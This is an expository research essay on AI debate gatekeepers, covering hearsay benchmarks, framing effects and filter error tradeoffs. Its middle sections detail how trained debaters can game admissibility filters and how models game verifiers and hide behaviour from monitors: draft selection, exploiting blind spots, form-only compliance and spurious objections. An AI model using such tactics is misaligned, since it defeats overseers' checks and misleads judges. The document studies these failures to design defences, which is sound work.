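Hearsay is a useful test of screening models because lawyers have labelled examples of it. LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, includes 94 short test scenarios for identifying hearsay, 41 of which contain it. In one hearsay scenario, a witness testifies that a friend told her Tom was in town, to prove that he was. Another scenario is not hearsay because a party offers Arthur's statement to Bill, in English, that he thinks Mary robbed the bank only to prove that Arthur knew English.

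Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, ran these scenarios on eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They scored the models with

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of hearsay statements the model flagged, FP is the number of other statements it flagged by mistake, and FN is the number of hearsay statements it missed. Models that saw a few worked examples averaged 73.2%, and models that reasoned step by step averaged 76.4%. These scores are less impressive than they look. A gatekeeper that called everything hearsay would have 41 true positives, 53 false positives and no misses, for an F1 of 61%.

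Structured decomposition splits the decision into steps. Here is how it would work for the cook's report that the stable boy saw the gardener burning paper.

1. A model picks out the statement, the claim it makes and the issue in dispute.
2. The model answers separate questions, such as whether the boy spoke outside the hearing and whether his words serve to prove what he claimed.
3. A program applies the definition of hearsay to these answers.

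This method averaged 75.9% on hearsay, and its gain over worked examples could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Individual models ranged from 58.3% to 86.4%. When the model made the final decision instead of the program, the average was almost the same, at 75.2%. The program never misapplies the definition, but the harder part seems to be reading the statement and working out why someone is offering it. This would probably be harder still in a debate, because debaters often don't say what each item is meant to prove, whereas that information is given in the LegalBench scenarios.

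The method also needs a rule whose conditions settle every case. Sadowski and Chudziak tried it on diagnosing respiratory infections, where the same symptoms can point to several illnesses. The method's F1 was 0.145, compared with 0.979 for a model that had simply seen examples. A ban on appeals to pity may be closer to diagnosis than to hearsay, because the conditions "mentions suffering" and "favours one suspect" apply to both the plea about the niece's home and the argument about her dependence on her aunt. A third condition, "has no bearing on the disputed fact", would separate them, but the model would have to make that judgment without help from the program.

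People are not very reliable at this either, since few readers of Liu and colleagues' manipulated detective debates could identify the type of manipulation.

### How the question changes the ruling

A gatekeeper's ruling can depend on the question's wording. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked more than 50 yes-or-no questions about each of 594 cases from law, finance and medicine, including the 94 hearsay scenarios. The facts of each case stayed the same, but the wording ranged from "Is this A?" to "This is not A, correct?", and many questions included a reason for one answer.

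Across all the questions, nine openly available models were right between 52.4% and 61.0% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. No model answered every question correctly for even one case. Most were more accurate when the right answer was "yes", which suggests a tendency to agree. The models were fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first, so a strong model that can reason should do better. Kim and colleagues combined results across subjects, so these figures don't measure performance on hearsay alone.

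A gatekeeper that tends to answer yes would strike too much if asked "Is this remark an appeal to pity?" and let too much through if asked "Is this remark acceptable?" The developer can ask both questions about the same remark and look for contradictions.

The result also applies to objections. An opponent who writes "This is an appeal to pity, because it mentions the niece's poverty" supplies both a conclusion and a reason for it, much like the leading questions in the experiment. It would be safer for the gatekeeper to rule on the remark in response to a neutral question before it reads the objection.

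### False admissions and false exclusions

A gatekeeper makes a false admission when it lets the judge read something that breaks the rule, and a false exclusion when it keeps out something that doesn't. It can usually reduce one error only by making more of the other. Structured decomposition showed this tradeoff when compared with worked examples. Across its three main tasks (hearsay, eligibility for clinical trials, and whether a scientific text applies a method to a task), it raised the share of positive cases that the models caught from 69.0% to 84.7%, but the share of flagged cases that were positive fell from 85.3% to 79.4%.

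About half of the test cases were positive, but most remarks in a real debate would probably obey the rules. The table applies the same rates to 100 remarks, first with 50 breaches and then with 5. It is a rough illustration, since applying an admissibility rule could be easier or harder than these tasks.

| Method | Breaches per 100 remarks | False admissions | False exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
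| Worked examples | 50 | 16 | 6 |
| Structured decomposition | 50 | 8 | 11 |
| Worked examples | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Structured decomposition | 5 | 1 | 21 |

When only 5 in 100 remarks break the rule, about three-quarters of the remarks the gatekeeper strikes are legitimate, even when it is given worked examples. With structured decomposition, the share is more than four-fifths. A gatekeeper that scores well on a balanced test could therefore do a lot of damage in ordinary debates.

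Wrongly admitting the plea hurts the debater who blames the niece, and wrongly excluding the motive argument hurts the debater who blames the gardener. Whether either error makes the verdict worse depends on which debater is right. If the gardener took the letter, the plea pushes the judge towards the correct answer for a bad reason. But over many debates, both errors probably hurt the honest side more. A debater with a false answer has less evidence and more need to appeal to pity, so it gains more when the judge hears arguments that break the rules. An honest debater has more good arguments that could be wrongly excluded.

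For a rule like this one, wrongly excluding a remark seems worse than wrongly admitting one. If the plea gets through, the opponent can point out that the niece's future proves nothing, but if the gatekeeper strikes the motive argument, the judge never learns of it. The gatekeeper should therefore strike a remark only when it is fairly sure the remark breaks the rule, unless experiments show that pleas still sway the judge after a reply. Returning the speech for rewriting also makes a false exclusion less harmful, because the debater can make the same point in different words.

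### Whether the gatekeeper can be the judge or a debater

A person who reads a plea in order to exclude it cannot then judge the debate as if they had not read it. A model can do both jobs if one copy acts as gatekeeper, removing pleas from the transcript, and another copy judges the edited version. But the two copies may share weaknesses. Suppose the gatekeeper misses 20% of pleas and 20% of pleas would sway the judge. If these weaknesses are unrelated, 4% of pleas get past the gatekeeper and sway the judge, but if the same pleas fool both, 20% do. Two copies of one model are likely to be closer to 20%, so a different model makes a better gatekeeper even if it is no more accurate.

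A gatekeeper that is a copy of one debater might favour that debater. Khan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models prefer their own text, but they found no clear sign that their judges ranked debaters built on the same model more highly. When both debaters are copies of one model, such a preference would favour neither. When they are different models, the gatekeeper might read pleas from the debater that shares its model more charitably. Developers can check for this by giving the gatekeeper identical remarks under each debater's name, and then rewriting the remarks in each model's style.

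How a gatekeeper is rewarded matters more than which model it was derived from. If training rewards the gatekeeper whenever a particular debater wins, the gatekeeper will learn to strike the other side's arguments. Keeping the gatekeeper fixed while the debaters train avoids this, but the debaters can then adapt to how it rules.

### Appeals

Courts let the losing side appeal a ruling on evidence, but such appeals rarely change a verdict. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count for 1990, when federal district courts held about 20,000 trials a year. Appeals courts reversed only thirty verdicts for errors about evidence, sixteen for wrongly admitting it and fourteen for wrongly excluding it. Trial courts may have made more mistakes than this, because an appeals court lets a verdict stand if it considers the error harmless.

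Appeals should be more useful in AI debate because a second ruling can take seconds and arrive before the judge reads anything. The debater whose motive argument the gatekeeper struck could ask a different model or a person to review the decision. Structured decomposition did not clearly improve accuracy on hearsay, but it would help with appeals because it records each step and the model's reason for it. The debater could then challenge the specific wrong answer, such as a finding that the niece's dependence on her aunt is irrelevant to the theft.

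Repeating the ruling several times and taking a majority vote is cheaper than bringing in a person. When Khan and colleagues did this with GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on debates, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and three votes were enough. In consultancy, voting slightly lowered accuracy. Voting cancels out random errors, but it won't correct a gatekeeper that consistently mistakes motive arguments for pleas.

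Developers can also avoid deciding many appeals by running the judge with and without the disputed remark. If both runs blame the gardener with about the same confidence, the ruling made no difference and nobody needs to review it. If the verdict changes, a person can examine the remark. Testing five disputed remarks one at a time takes six runs, including one with none of them. Testing every combination takes 2⁵ = 32 runs, which may be worthwhile when two remarks matter only together. For example, one remark might be that the niece has inherited money, and the other that the inheritance depends on the missing letter.

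## How an admissibility filter can be gamed

The accuracy figures for screening models come from remarks that nobody wrote to get past a filter, and debaters trained to win are a harder test. An admissibility filter automatically blocks, marks or penalises material that breaks a rule, but it responds only to signs it can detect, such as a listed word or a resemblance to earlier appeals to pity. These signs are a proxy for what the rule is meant to keep out. Training rewards any argument that passes the filter and persuades the judge, so an improper argument without the signs is rewarded as much as a good one. Carro and colleagues, for instance, told their debaters to use "persuasive rhetoric" as well as logic and to remember that winning was the main objective.

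### Choosing from sixteen drafts

Suppose a filter blocks 95% of improper arguments, and the debater who blames the gardener writes 16 independent drafts of an improper argument. The chance that the filter blocks them all is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, so the chance that at least one passes is 56%. Over three rounds with 16 drafts each, that chance rises to 91%. To keep it below 5% in a single round, the filter would have to block about 99.7% of improper arguments. Khan and colleagues' debaters also chose from 16 drafts, but they selected the most persuasive one and had no filter to pass.

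This assumes that the debater learns which drafts pass before submitting one. If it has to submit a draft without knowing, an improper one gets through only 5% of the time. But returning a blocked speech for rewriting gives the debater more attempts. With two rewrites allowed, the chance that an improper speech gets through rises to 14%, so a gatekeeper should limit the number of rewrites.

Drafts from one model usually resemble each other. Suppose the filter misses half the improper arguments of one kind and blocks all the others. If that kind makes up 10% of improper arguments, the filter blocks 95% overall. But if all 16 drafts are variations on one argument, either all or none of them are of that kind, and the chance that any passes is only about 10%.

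Training reverses this advantage. Every improper draft that passes is of the kind the filter misses, so a debater rewarded for passing will learn to write that kind. Half of the debater's improper drafts then pass, up from 5%, while the filter still scores 95% on the original test set. If the filter's mistakes were purely random, the debater would have no pattern to learn, provided the filter stored its rulings so that nobody could resubmit the same draft until it passed. Developers can retrain the filter on the drafts it missed, but the debater can then adapt to the new filter.

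### Training against an imperfect checker

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far selection against a proxy can go before it does harm. A large "gold" reward model, which scores answers, stood in for human preferences, and smaller proxy models learned to imitate its scores. The researchers then optimised answers for the proxy score and tracked the gold score. When they picked the best of several drafts, the gold score roughly followed

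R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model originally wrote. The gold score rises until d = α/2β and then falls, even as the proxy score continues to improve. Picking from drafts increases d slowly, from about 1.35 with 16 drafts to 2.13 with 256. Larger answering models did better overall but overoptimised by similar amounts.

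Collecting more labelled data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the basic set-up with newer models and up to 300,000 labelled comparisons. It finds that a curve based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fits the results well.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and rewards those that pass. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

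Moya and colleagues explain how a rising pass rate can hide falling accuracy. If the checker accepts a share p of answers, and a share q of those are wrong, then the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 20% to 60%. The share that is accepted and correct falls from 40% to 32%, although the higher pass rate makes training appear to be going well.

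Wrong answers that are accepted influence learning in proportion to their share of all accepted answers, so a large share can reinforce itself. In a simpler simulation, accuracy improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start and declined throughout when 50% were. At 30%, it improved at first and then declined. An admissibility filter might similarly improve verdicts early in training and make them worse later.

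Models already in use have gamed a checker in a similar way. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models to find a rule that explained why some trains went east and others west, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead. A checker that tested only whether each train had the right label accepted the list, though such a list can't classify a new train.

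GPT-5-mini did this 0 times with low reasoning effort, 32 times with medium and 84 with high. Of the 498 such answers across all models, 458 came from the harder half of the tasks. The GPT-4-family and Ministral models, which were not trained with verifiable rewards, never did it. All the tasks were of one type, so the frequencies may not hold for other types.

Researchers disagree about how much training adds to this behaviour. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In the first, training tolerates checker noise of up to 20%, and any gaming comes from the original model. In the second, training amplifies small amounts of gaming, and systematic errors can slow learning or make it collapse. Both could be right if they concern different kinds of error, since a model can learn to exploit a consistent mistake but not a random one. A filter's mistakes about appeals to pity are likely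 to be consistent, because they depend on how the debater words the appeal.

These experiments had no opponent to expose the errors, so their results may overstate the danger in debate. In the training study by Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic kept the judge reliable for longer.

### How debaters can satisfy a rule and defeat its purpose

Compliance in form only is meeting a rule's wording while ignoring its purpose, as the lists of trains did. In the letter debate, a debater facing a ban on character evidence might offer the gardener's old theft as proof that he knows how to force a desk. If someone opened this desk with its key, that skill is irrelevant, but the judge still learns that the gardener was a thief. Courts have the same problem under Rule 404, where the trial judge must decide whether the lawyer's stated purpose matters to the case.

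Misleading selection uses material that the rules allow, such as genuine quotations. Suppose the story contains 60 details about the niece, who is innocent, and each has a 5% chance of looking incriminating. On average, three will look incriminating, and a debater can quote only those. A filter that checks each quotation separately will admit all three.

Courts mostly let lawyers choose their own evidence and rely on the other side to fill the gaps. One exception, from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), requires American prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the defendant. A similar duty could help when a debater has run searches or experiments that its opponent has not seen, but it would add nothing to the letter debate, since both debaters have the whole story.

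A debater can use the rules against an honest opponent by making tactical objections. Suppose the gardener's alibi depends on ten separate observations, and the other debater objects to all of them. If each objection independently has a 10% chance of being wrongly upheld, the chance that all ten observations survive is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Losing one observation may leave a gap in the alibi long enough for the gardener to have taken the letter.

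Kenton and colleagues found that their critic learned to quibble about ambiguities in a problem's wording, such as whether its numbers had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's votes but occasionally gained the critic a fraction of the reward. Lawyers can also use objections to disrupt questioning or hint to a witness how to answer. Federal rules for depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses before trial, therefore require objections to be concise and not to argue or suggest an answer. A court can penalise anyone who frustrates fair questioning.

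A filter can also make the judge trust whatever it admits. Suppose 20 of every 100 remarks are improper and the filter blocks 19 of them without excluding anything proper. Only 1 of the 81 remarks that reach the judge is improper, so some trust is reasonable. If the debater learns to get half its improper remarks through, 10 of 90 are improper, about nine times the earlier rate. A judge that trusts the filter as much as before may be easier to mislead than one that never had a filter. In a study by Elasky and colleagues, some judges checked less once a critic had spoken, and a filter's approval might have a similar effect.

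Jurors can take a trial judge's decision to admit testimony as an endorsement of it. The committee note to the 2000 amendment of Rule 702 supports not calling a witness an "expert" in front of the jury, so that the court does not appear to endorse the witness's opinion. A debate could likewise avoid labelling admitted remarks "approved". Verified quotations would still carry some appearance of endorsement, because the judge relies on the marks that show they are verified.

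### Exact, hidden and rotating checks

When an exact check replaces a judgment call, a debater cannot get past the filter by persuasion. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this advantage over learned critics, but notes that exact checks are still vulnerable to specification gaming, in which a model meets the stated criterion without doing the intended task. The digit and train checkers were both exact, but neither covered everything it was supposed to control.

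Developers can look for mistakes in a checker before any model trains against it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing, which means feeding the checker many varied inputs to find wrong ones it accepts. Fuzzing should find programming errors, such as a code checker running only the tests the model can see. It is less likely to reveal that the rule itself measures the wrong thing.

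Another option is to add a model that checks whether an answer fulfils the purpose of the instruction. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that this takes extra memory and computing time during training. Adding the model also brings back a judgment that a debater can learn to influence.

Hiding the filter's rules offers limited protection, because a debater in training can learn them from its rewards. Hiding them also makes an honest debater more likely to break them by accident. Rotating between filters helps more if they make different mistakes. Suppose there are three filters, each of which misses half the improper arguments of one kind and 5% of the rest. If each misses a different kind and the developer picks one at random for each debate, a debater that specialises in one kind gets 20% of its improper arguments through, compared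 with 50% against a single filter that misses that kind. If all three miss the same kind, rotation makes no difference.

The closest experimental evidence comes from the train tasks. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one with an ordinary checker and one with a stricter checker that renamed all the trains and cars before testing the answer. A rule such as "Trains carrying red cars go east" still worked after the renaming, but a list of the old names did not. The copy trained with the ordinary checker increasingly gave answers that failed after renaming, while the other copy hardly ever did.

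This worked because renaming broke the shortcut but left a real rule intact. A debate filter would need a change that does the same. Renaming the niece and the gardener would not distinguish a plea for pity from an argument about motive, because it would leave both intact.

### Opponents and false objections

Unlike a fixed filter, an opponent rewarded for exposing breaches can adapt as the debater changes its tactics. Kenton and colleagues found some support for training the opponent and debater together. In preliminary runs with critics that did not train, the results were similar to or worse than those without a critic.

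But the reward for reporting a breach has to depend on whether the breach is real. Kenton and colleagues cite another group's experiments in which the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. They also trained a critic using the answer key. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well but made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. Similarly, an opponent might notice a plea for pity but fail to convince the gatekeeper.

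A penalty for failed objections works only if the gatekeeper can tell valid objections from baseless ones. Suppose a successful objection is worth g to the debater, a failed one costs c, and the gatekeeper upholds objections of that kind with probability u. Objecting pays when

c/g < u/(1 − u)

For an obvious breach, the gatekeeper might uphold 90% of valid objections and 5% of baseless ones. Any penalty between about 0.05g and 9g deters the baseless objections without deterring the valid ones. For a subtle breach, it might uphold 30% of valid objections and 20% of baseless ones, so the penalty would have to be between about 0.25g and 0.43g. A penalty of 0.5g for all breaches would work for obvious ones but stop honest debaters from objecting to subtle ones.

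Kenton and colleagues did not test such a penalty. A developer could start by penalising only objections made under rules that the gatekeeper applies reliably, and have someone review the other objections after the debate.

### Audits

The filter's own records cannot show how often it admits material it should reject. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for a fixed checker. They compare a world in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. If the checker accepts the same answers in both, training produces the same records, so a monitor that relies only on those records cannot tell the two worlds apart, however much data it collects from that checker.

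An audit supplies the missing information by having a person or a more reliable process check whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues used the results to push the model away from accepted errors, while adjusting each update so that it did not slow the overall growth in accepted answers. In the digit experiment, auditing every accepted answer raised accuracy to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

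The result is encouraging, but the audits were always right and the errors followed one simple pattern. The theory also assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, whereas an admissibility filter will sometimes block a proper argument. Developers would therefore need to audit what the filter excludes as well as what it admits.

In the letter debate, a person with the full story could check a random sample of admitted remarks and mark those that break a rule. If 100 remarks contain no breach, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 3%. Developers would have to repeat this audit as training continues. They would also have to repeat any test that uses stories with known culprits to compare verdicts with and without the filter. A model trained against a monitor may learn to hide a behaviour instead of dropping it, so developers should keep some audits out of training.

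### Counting only passed checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) proposes a more radical defence. The reviewer can ask an AI system for explanations, but only passed checks count towards accepting its claim.

1. The AI states a claim, which stays fixed during the review.
2. The reviewer chooses a check and asks the AI for the details needed to carry it out. The choice must include enough randomness, or the check must be strong enough, to give a false claim a known chance of failing.
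3. If the check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim. If it passes, the reviewer multiplies an evidence score, which starts at 1, by 1/q̄.
4. The reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, or rejects it if the allotted number of rounds runs out first.

Here δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

where q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is the lowest chance that the reviewer performs the check correctly.

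One example is checking the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers). Recomputing the product is slow, but Freivalds' check, a faster test that uses random numbers, catches a wrong product at least half the time, so q = 1/2. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, each pass doubles the score. With δ = 5%, the score must reach 20, which takes five passes. If the reviewer performs only 90% of checks correctly, q̄ is 0.55 and reaching 20 takes six passes.

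When the claim is false, the expected score never rises from one round to the next. The score is like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and has no advantage in the game, so the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee holds whatever the AI says, as long as the bounds on q and c are right. Flattery and irrelevant facts don't help the AI unless they make the reviewer worse at the checks.

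The tradeoff is that the claim must be definitely true or false, and there must be checks with a known chance of exposing it if it is false. "The niece took the letter" is hard to test this way, because a false accusation could be consistent with almost every page of the story. "The gardener appears in none of the afternoon's study scenes" is easier to test, because the reviewer can list those scenes and check them.

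Some claims also need far too many random checks. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements but might break only one, which could be any of them. If δ = 5% and the reviewer performs each check correctly 90% of the time, the schedule must pass more than 300 random checks. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss a single broken requirement about 1% of the time, if the reviewer's mistakes were independent. Random checks are worthwhile mainly when a false claim would fail a large share of them.

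The method may also reject many true claims. In the example with six passes, a reviewer who performs each check correctly 90% of the time is guaranteed to accept a true claim only 53% of the time (0.9⁶), even if the AI always supplies what is needed. More checks would lower this guaranteed rate.

The guarantee covers one review of one claim. If an AI could submit 16 different false claims for separate reviews, each with δ = 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds could again reach 56%. Someone also has to justify the values of q and c, and c has to hold even if the AI presents accurate details in a confusing way.

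Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method with people. Their simulations used AI models in both roles, without the prescribed checks or the threshold. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to difficult science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet was told to be strategic. On a harder exam, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones. These results are weak evidence about the proposed method, but they suggest that letting a judge choose its own questions is not enough.

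The proposal by Zhang and colleagues has only one AI, but its rules would allow an opponent. The reviewer may mix random checks with questions prompted by the conversation, as long as the probability of a random check is fixed before each round. In a debate, the opponent could suggest those questions. If half the rounds on average used Freivalds' check and we assume the opponent's questions catch nothing, q would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and a reviewer who made no mistakes would need 11 passes instead of five.
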